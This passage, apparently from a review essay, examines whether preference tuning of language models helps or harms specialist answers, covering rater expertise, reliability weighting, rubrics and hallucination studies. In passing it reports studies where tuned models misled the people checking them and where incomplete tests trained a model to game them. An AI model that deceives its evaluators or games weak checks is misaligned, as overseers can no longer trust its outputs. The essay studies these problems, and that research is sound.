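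Tuning might also make a model make up more facts. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, suspect that it does because raters reward fluent and confident answers. Their example is a rater who prefers a polished sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra". They tested ordinary DPO on seven models that were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers' factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any answer that scored below 5 as a hallucination.

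| Model | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |

The hallucination rate rose in five models after DPO and fell in two. Chaduvula and colleagues emphasise the increases, but the two models that improved had hallucinated most, and the average over all seven barely changed (22.0% before and 22.1% after). DPO may pull a model toward the quality of the answers in its training pairs, which would help a poor model and harm a good one. If so, mediocre preference data would be a bigger problem for a model that already answers specialist questions well.

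The researchers' modified version of DPO did much better, with a rate of 8.2% for Qwen2-7B. It swaps a pair whenever the chosen answer is less factual than the rejected one, and gives extra weight to factual differences. This suggests that much of the problem came from which answers were chosen in the data, not from DPO itself. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the modified models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as factual. A small judge model may also mistake unusual but correct statements for fabrications, and specialist answers contain more such statements than everyday ones.

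None of these figures measures how confidently the models state their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that their tuned models misled more of the people checking them. That comes closer to showing that tuning makes errors more persuasive, but the study covered reading and programming tasks, not specialist advice.

### Rising examination scores

Finished models have become much better at expert-level exams such as GPQA, whatever happens in the preference stage. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of open models with about 32 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 answers 44.6% of GPQA questions correctly and its successor, Qwen 3, 67.3%. The Allen Institute's own model rose from 36.4% with OLMo 2 to about 57% with Olmo 3.1 Think. These four mid-sized models are not the strongest of 2026, but their developers tuned all of them. Gains of 20 points or more would be very hard to explain if tuning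 generally ruined specialist knowledge.

These gains don't show that preference-based tuning is harmless, because other parts of training could have produced them. Olmo 3 had already reached 55.7% after SFT, before the preference stage, so nearly all of its lead over OLMo 2 came from earlier changes, such as better scientific training text and examples of step-by-step reasoning. In other models, verifiable rewards may have added more. If other stages raise the score, a small loss from preference tuning can go unnoticed.

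A model can also get better at specialist subjects while getting worse at recalling obscure facts. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 Think, the score on the MMLU examination rose from 77.1 to 86.4, while the score on PopQA, which tests recall of rare facts, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Ettinger and colleagues noticed a slight decline in general knowledge in the base models too, and attribute it to the larger share of science, mathematics and code in the original training text. Most of this shift may therefore have nothing to do with raters' preferences.

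Examinations also differ from advice in that they give the model all the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, while a real user may leave out something important and doesn't supply any options. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on an American bar examination, although models of that kind often invented citations when asked about local or obscure law. In another study they describe, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's symptoms. Both findings show that models with good general scores can have serious weaknesses, but neither shows that tuning caused those weaknesses.

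Olmo also provides an example of examination scores and ratings of open-ended answers moving in opposite directions. During the extended reinforcement learning that produced version 3.1, its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while its score on AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to ordinary requests with those of an older GPT-4 model, adjusting for length. Ratings of a model's everyday answers can thus fall as its mathematics improves, so it would be unsafe to infer the quality of its advice from examinations alone.

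### What specialists think of open-ended answers

Language-model judges prefer the output of preference-tuned models. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score of the 70B Tülu model from 26.3 to 49.6 and that of Olmo 3 Think from 69.1 to 78.6. But we can't use a judge that resembles general readers to determine whether general readers reward the wrong things. Like a non-specialist rater, it might rate a smooth explanation of the textbook formula higher than a terse statement of the exact interval.

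The studies by Afolabi and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues come closer to what is needed because physicians judged the answers in the first and people with graduate degrees in the second. Both show that specialists distinguish between fluent answers. But the answers came from finished systems that differed in size, in training text and in many other ways, so any preference physicians had for one company's model over another's might have had nothing to do with preference-based tuning.

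Whether preference-based tuning makes answers too general is still largely untested, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Reward models rate vague answers higher than people do, which could make a tuned model vaguer. But people in the *PRISM-X* experiment rated preference-tuned models as more specific than models without the tuning. These ratings can't replace a specialist's, because a user may find an answer specific when it contains concrete examples, while a specialist notices that it leaves out a crucial condition.

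### An experiment that would settle more of it

A better test would start from a single SFT model and vary only who compares the answers. Olmo 3 would be a suitable choice because its training data and the model versions from each stage are public. Researchers could count how often a subject appears in the training text and sort questions by rarity in advance.

The researchers would first draw many answers to each question from the SFT model to see whether any were good specialist answers that tuning could promote. If none were, a poor result would reflect earlier training rather than the raters' choices. Specialists and non-specialists would then compare the same pairs of answers, and the researchers would train one model on each group's choices, using the same number of comparisons, algorithm and KL penalty. They would repeat the training a few times with different random seeds to measure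 how much two models differ by chance.

Specialists usually differ from non-specialists in more than their knowledge of the subject. They may be better paid, more patient or better educated in general. One solution is to recruit, say, statisticians and physicians and have both groups rate answers in both fields, so that each person is a specialist in one field and a non-specialist in the other. If statisticians' choices produced better answers about statistics than physicians' choices did, but worse answers about medicine, general education or diligence could not explain the difference.

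Specialists who had not taken part in the rating would judge the finished models' answers to new questions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They would mark factual errors, unwarranted confidence and missing details separately. The researchers would also have to compare answers of similar length, because experts and non-experts differ slightly in how much they favour long ones. Ordinary users should judge some of the answers too, since an answer that a statistician finds complete may be useless to the person who asked.

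Three comparisons would bear directly on the complaint:

- If the model tuned on non-specialists' choices does worse than the SFT model on specialist questions, tuning has made the answers worse in the plainest sense.
- If it does better than the SFT model but worse than the model tuned on specialists' choices, non-specialist raters have improved the answers but left further improvement unrealised.
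- If the two tuned models do equally well even on rare subjects, the raters' training matters less than critics suppose, and any loss probably comes from the optimisation or from what comparisons fail to record.

The experiment would be laborious but possible. Researchers would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a 60–40 preference among judges from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the preference is stronger for rare subjects would take nearly 400 comparisons each for rare and common subjects, if judges split 60–40 on the rare ones and evenly on the common ones. With three levels of rarity and three pairs of models, that comes to about 3,600 judgements, or 900 hours of specialists' time at fifteen minutes each. Hwang and colleagues found that specialists often disagree with one another, so several should judge each pair of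 answers, which would multiply the hours.

Some of the data for a smaller version already exists in MultiPref. A researcher could train one model on the experts' choices and another on the non-experts', then have specialists compare the two models' answers. But most of MultiPref's prompts come from ordinary use, so the study could easily find no difference because it included few questions that only a specialist could judge.

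## Ways to give specialist knowledge more weight in training

In the confidence-interval example, two of the ten raters are specialists, and tuning at β = 0.1 leaves S, the exact interval, with only 4% of the model's answers. If more of the ten were specialists and nothing else changed, S's share would rise steeply:

| Specialists among ten raters | G's share of the picks | S's share of the tuned model's answers |
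|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 35% |
| 4 | 44% | 88% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 99% |

S passes 50% when about a third of the raters are specialists. Once half are specialists, adding more changes almost nothing, because the weak penalty already lets the tuned model answer S nearly every time. Better tools could work as well as better-trained raters. If non-specialists had a program that tested each method on simulated data, and therefore chose G, the textbook formula, 40% of the time instead of 70%, G would get 33% of all picks and S would make up more than 99% of the tuned model's answers.

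Real remedies are harder to assess than this arithmetic suggests, because most of the evidence for them comes from simulations, tests of reward models, or measures of user satisfaction. Little of it comes from specialists reading a tuned model's answers.

### Hiring raters who know the field

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers should select raters for their expertise if they treat raters' choices as evidence about which answer is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA largely followed this principle when they built *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Raters of science and mathematics questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. The remaining 46% of the comparisons covered general questions, for which the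 requirements were less strict. Three to five people judged each pair of answers and briefly justified their choices. They could check claims online but not use language models.

Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and threw out pairs where even those were far apart. The raters' agreement in the remaining data is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, but after this filtering the figures can't show whether specialists agree more than other people do. The filter may also work against specialist knowledge, because if only one of five raters notices an error, her judgement is the most likely to be removed as an outlier.

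The researchers trained a separate reward model on each part of the data to see what that part contributed. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of answer pairs in which one answer is better, usually because the other contains a mistake. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, knowledge only | JudgeBench, coding only |
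|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 54.8 |

The science comparisons gave no clear advantage over the general ones, either overall or on knowledge questions. They matched the general comparisons with about a quarter of the data, which could mean that each science comparison carried more information, or only that a reward model doesn't need many comparisons. The two sets also contain different questions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

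The software engineers' comparisons produced the worst result on coding problems, barely better than guessing, but surprisingly the best result on knowledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions caused the poor coding result, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test measures only correctness. A reward model can learn from experts' knowledge only if the developer asks them to judge what they know about.

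Specialist comparisons did not prevent a bias toward longer answers either. One reward model was trained on the general, science and code data together, so specialists had supplied about 42% of its comparisons. It scored a short correct answer above an equally short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The best reward models in the study beat earlier ones by roughly ten points on both tests. But among those that output only a score, the model trained solely on the multilingual comparisons had the highest RM-Bench result, 82.4%. The raters for those comparisons needed to be fluent in a language but did not need training in a field.

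Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to tune Llama 3.3 70B. Tuning with the reward model trained with specialist data raised its score from 54.8 to 62.2 on the part of WildBench that covers requests for information and advice. Tuning with an older reward model, trained without that data, raised it to 61.9. WildBench uses language models as judges, so a specialist might have seen a larger difference between the two tuned versions, or none.

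AI companies evidently think specialists are worth paying for. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them, directly or through contractors, even though these companies could have used the strongest available language models as raters instead. They cite xAI's job board and the websites of two contractors, Scale AI and Surge AI. These sources don't show what share of the comparisons specialists make, or whether the resulting assistants answer specialist questions better.

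Specialists are expensive, and they don't all want the same answer. Their disagreement matters less when the choice is between G and S. One statistician may prefer the exact interval and another the Wilson interval, but both would choose either one over G. Disagreement is a bigger problem when every answer is sound and specialists weigh the answers' qualities differently, as they did when Hwang and colleagues had them compare research reports. A panel of statisticians might also favour a compact derivation of the exact interval over the rule of three, even though the rule of three gives a layperson a usable figure in one step.

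### Sending each question to the right rater

A developer needs specialists for only some comparisons. If 1% of prompts concern statistics, statisticians could make half the comparisons on those prompts while supplying only 0.5% of all comparisons.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated sending each comparison to the teacher most reliable on it. Four artificial teachers compared short recordings of a simulated machine learning to balance a pole or to walk. Each teacher chose between two recordings with log-odds equal to the difference in the recordings' true rewards multiplied by a reliability factor, which was high only for recordings in the teacher's own area. Consulting the most reliable teacher for each pair, instead of a random one, raised the final reward from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. These are averages of only five runs,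 and the walking result is more convincing because the balancing results varied widely (standard deviations above 330).

The program could pick the right teacher because the researchers had set the reliability factors themselves. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this would not be feasible with real people, whose expertise isn't directly visible to an algorithm. Degrees and work experience are a partial guide to expertise, and NVIDIA used them to allocate questions. But many people with science degrees would not know how to interpret a result of zero successes in twenty trials.

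### Working out who is reliable

Several methods infer raters' reliability from the ratings themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair of responses has a true preference that nobody observes. Its algorithm first estimates that preference from the votes, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated reliability. It then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often their votes match the estimated preferences, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. During training, pairs on which reliable raters disagree get less weight, but always at least half the full weight. The paper reports better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

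This method treats raters as reliable when they agree with the estimated consensus. That can help specialists if non-specialists choose at random between answers like G and S. Two statisticians who each pick S 95% of the time will agree with each other on about 90% of such pairs, while anyone else will agree with them about half the time. The statisticians' agreement is then the only pattern in the votes, so the algorithm should find it. But if the non-specialists tend to prefer the familiar formula, they form a consensus of their own.

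Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show why the votes alone can't settle which consensus is right. Their method gives each rater k a trust value α_k and assumes:

P(rater k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(α_k · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])

If the trust value α_k is positive, rater k tends to choose the answer with the higher reward, and if it is zero, her choices are unrelated to the reward. If it is negative, she tends to choose the answer with the lower reward, so the method counts her votes in reverse. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, because the two minus signs cancel. The data therefore fit equally well whether the majority or the dissenters are right.

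Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for every option, so the majority determines the direction of the first update. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". In simulations with three reliable raters and one who systematically preferred the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. When the rewards started at large random values instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs. With one reliable rater and three who systematically preferred the worse option, starting from zero never led to the right direction.

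In the confidence-interval example, such a method could misclassify the two statisticians as saboteurs. The first fit would favour G, which has 57% of the picks, and the statisticians oppose G more consistently than any other raters. Fully reversing their votes would raise G's share to 75%. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would then give the exact interval about once in 90,000 answers. The statisticians would be misclassified only if the method estimated trust from questions like this one. Over a broad mix of questions, they would mostly agree with everyone else and keep a high trust value, but a single value per rater would then give them no extra weight on statistics questions.

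Related methods share the problem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 raters in MultiPref and gave less weight to those whose choices consistently conflicted with the preferences the model was learning. MultiPref records which raters are experts, so a researcher could check whether experts or other raters lost influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to comparisons that match the model's preferences and adjusts only those that conflict with them. This worked well in tests with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed, but once a model has learned the popular answer, a specialist's correct choice may look like a reversed label. The paper also finds that no method can reliably identify mistakes between answers of similar quality when each comparison has only one rating.

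Expertise is even harder to recognise when raters choose between only two options. *REALM* (2026) estimates an expertise value for each rater without using correct answers. On four datasets with more than two options, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for a rater whose true value was 0.9. On a dataset with two options, the estimate for the reliable rater fell to 0.28. Two people guessing between two options agree half the time by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence of expertise.

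Developers can avoid rewarding conformity by judging raters on something other than their agreement with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, filtered raters by how often they contradicted themselves. If each rater in the example judged the same pair twice, a specialist would repeat her choice about 90% of the time and a non-specialist 58%. Weighting raters by how far they exceed the 50% expected from guessing would cut G's share of the picks from 57% to 34%. But this assumes that each non-specialist sometimes changes her choice. If 70% of them always choose G and the rest always choose S, they are all perfectly consistent and would get more weight than the specialists.

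A safer approach is to mix in questions that specialists have already settled and, for each field separately, weight raters by their scores on those questions. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Czempin and colleagues, that uses a small set of trusted comparisons to help choose between versions of a reward model. Such a set can show which consensus is right, regardless of how many raters hold it. Specialists have to spend time preparing the set, but each settled question can test many raters.

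Peer prediction might work without any questions with known answers. It scores an answer by how much that answer helps predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) presents it as an alternative to majority voting, which depends on a truthful majority, and tests it on written reasoning of 300 to 1,000 words. The participants were language models, though, so it is unclear how well the method would identify a statistician among human raters.

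### Rubrics and automatic checks

A developer can ask whether an answer meets specific criteria instead of asking which answer a rater prefers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives an example from DeepMind, where Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether replies broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A specialist can write the criteria once as a rubric, which people or language models with less training can then apply.

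For the interval question, a statistician might award 5 points for an upper limit between 14% and 18%, 3 points for a warning that the textbook formula fails when there are no successes, and 2 points for explaining what the limit means. G would get 2 points at most. A bare statement of S would get 5, and a reply that used the rule of three, gave the warning, and explained the limit would get all 10. Nobody has to choose between G and S, so the familiarity of the textbook formula no longer matters.

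A rubric gives no points for anything its author didn't foresee. If all twenty trials were repeated measurements of one patient, none of these intervals would be valid. The best reply would include a question about whether the trials were independent, but it would get no points for that. The author can add points for such checks. This is an advantage over comparisons, where even well-informed raters may prefer a shorter answer that leaves the checks out. But a model may then learn to include every item on the list whether or not the reader needs it. The points for each item are also partly a matter of taste. For example, giving clear explanation 2 points instead of 5 favours readers who need little explanation.

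A person or language model that doesn't understand a criterion may also apply it wrongly. Having the scoring model reason before scoring seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained reward models that first write a critique, and the best of them scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, against 73.7% for their best ordinary reward model. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised this to 78.6%. But even a single critique takes more than a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary score, which makes the method much less practical for RLHF.

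A verifiable reward removes the scorer's judgement, and a script that checks the interval's endpoints would give G no reward. But whoever writes the script has to decide which answers count as right. If it accepts only the exact upper limit of 16.8%, it will reject the Wilson interval's 16% and the rule of three's 15%, both of which a statistician could defend. The script also can't detect an unclear explanation or a bad argument that reaches the right number. An incomplete check can even train the model to do the wrong thing, as the two easiest tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

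Wang and colleagues note that developers who use automatic rewards for mathematics, logic and programming still stress the need for human feedback on other matters, such as whether a story is engaging. Specialist advice can often be checked automatically only in part. A script can check a dose or an endpoint, but not whether this reader needed to hear about an exception. A sensible compromise is to let a script remove the wrong answers and have raters choose among the rest. Once the script has removed G, a non-specialist who prefers the rule of three to the exact interval does little harm, because both are usable.

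### Keeping disagreement visible

A reward model normally reduces everything raters think of an answer to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores. In one version, it outputs an average score m and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

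Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. When people disagree about an answer, the model can fit their choices by giving that answer a large spread. The spread reflects real differences between raters, so it won't necessarily shrink with more data.

To measure disagreement across a dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences in how people judge them. On Anthropic's comparisons, r² was 0.89 when raters judged helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two standards, even though the training data was not labelled to show which standard applied to each comparison.

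A developer can then reward answers based on a score near the bottom of their range instead of their average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. In another version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, the reward model gave the harmful reply the higher average score 32.1% of the time. Using the lowest 1% of the range instead reduced this to 13.4% without making the model any worse at judging helpfulness. The ordinary reward model's rate was 25.1%.

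The study did not look at expertise, and this kind of caution could either help or hurt answers to specialist questions. If non-specialists consider G and S equally good but specialists consider G useless, G has the lower minimum and S wins. But if many non-specialists find S incomprehensible, it has a low minimum too, and the winner may be a vague answer that nobody minds, which is the blandness that critics complain about. A more promising use is to send the answers with the widest ranges to specialists, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such answers by hand. This would miss errors that no rater noticed.

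Preference matching preserves disagreement too, but in this example most users would still get the useless interval.

### Fitting the answer to the reader

A statistician and a layperson may both be right to prefer different answers to the same question, and no choice of raters can produce a single answer that suits both. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had a chatbot adjust its level of detail, vocabulary and conceptual difficulty to the user's expertise on each question. Like verbalized sampling, this method changes the prompt rather than the model's training.

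The system estimates expertise on a five-point scale from the wording of the question and the rhythm of the user's typing, including pauses and corrections. One participant asked for "everything" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. The wording alone suggested a beginner, but the user typed the technical terms fluently, so the system correctly classified them as an expert. Across 1,270 questions from 40 participants, the system's estimates differed from the users' own ratings by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.49 when it used only the wording. Most of the information therefore came from the wording, while the typing data improved the estimates slightly but reduced privacy somewhat.

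In a follow-up, 16 of the participants returned and rated three answers to each of 522 questions they had asked earlier. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.01 for answers fitted to the expertise they had reported, 3.98 for answers fitted to the system's estimate, and 3.59 for answers with no fitting. The difference between the two kinds of fitted answer could be due to chance, but both scored clearly higher than the unfitted answers. The benefit was uneven, and at the middle level of expertise, fitting answers to the expertise participants had reported made almost no difference (3.67 against 3.66).

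The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 23 in the follow-up, and only 25 of the 522 questions came from people who considered themselves experts on the subject. For those questions, fitting answers to the reported level raised satisfaction from 3.52 to 4.28, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that people's ratings of their own expertise may not match their proficiency. The participants also rated their satisfaction, not whether the answers were correct. A beginner could be delighted with a friendly explanation of the textbook formula, but she needs a valid interval as much as the statistician does.
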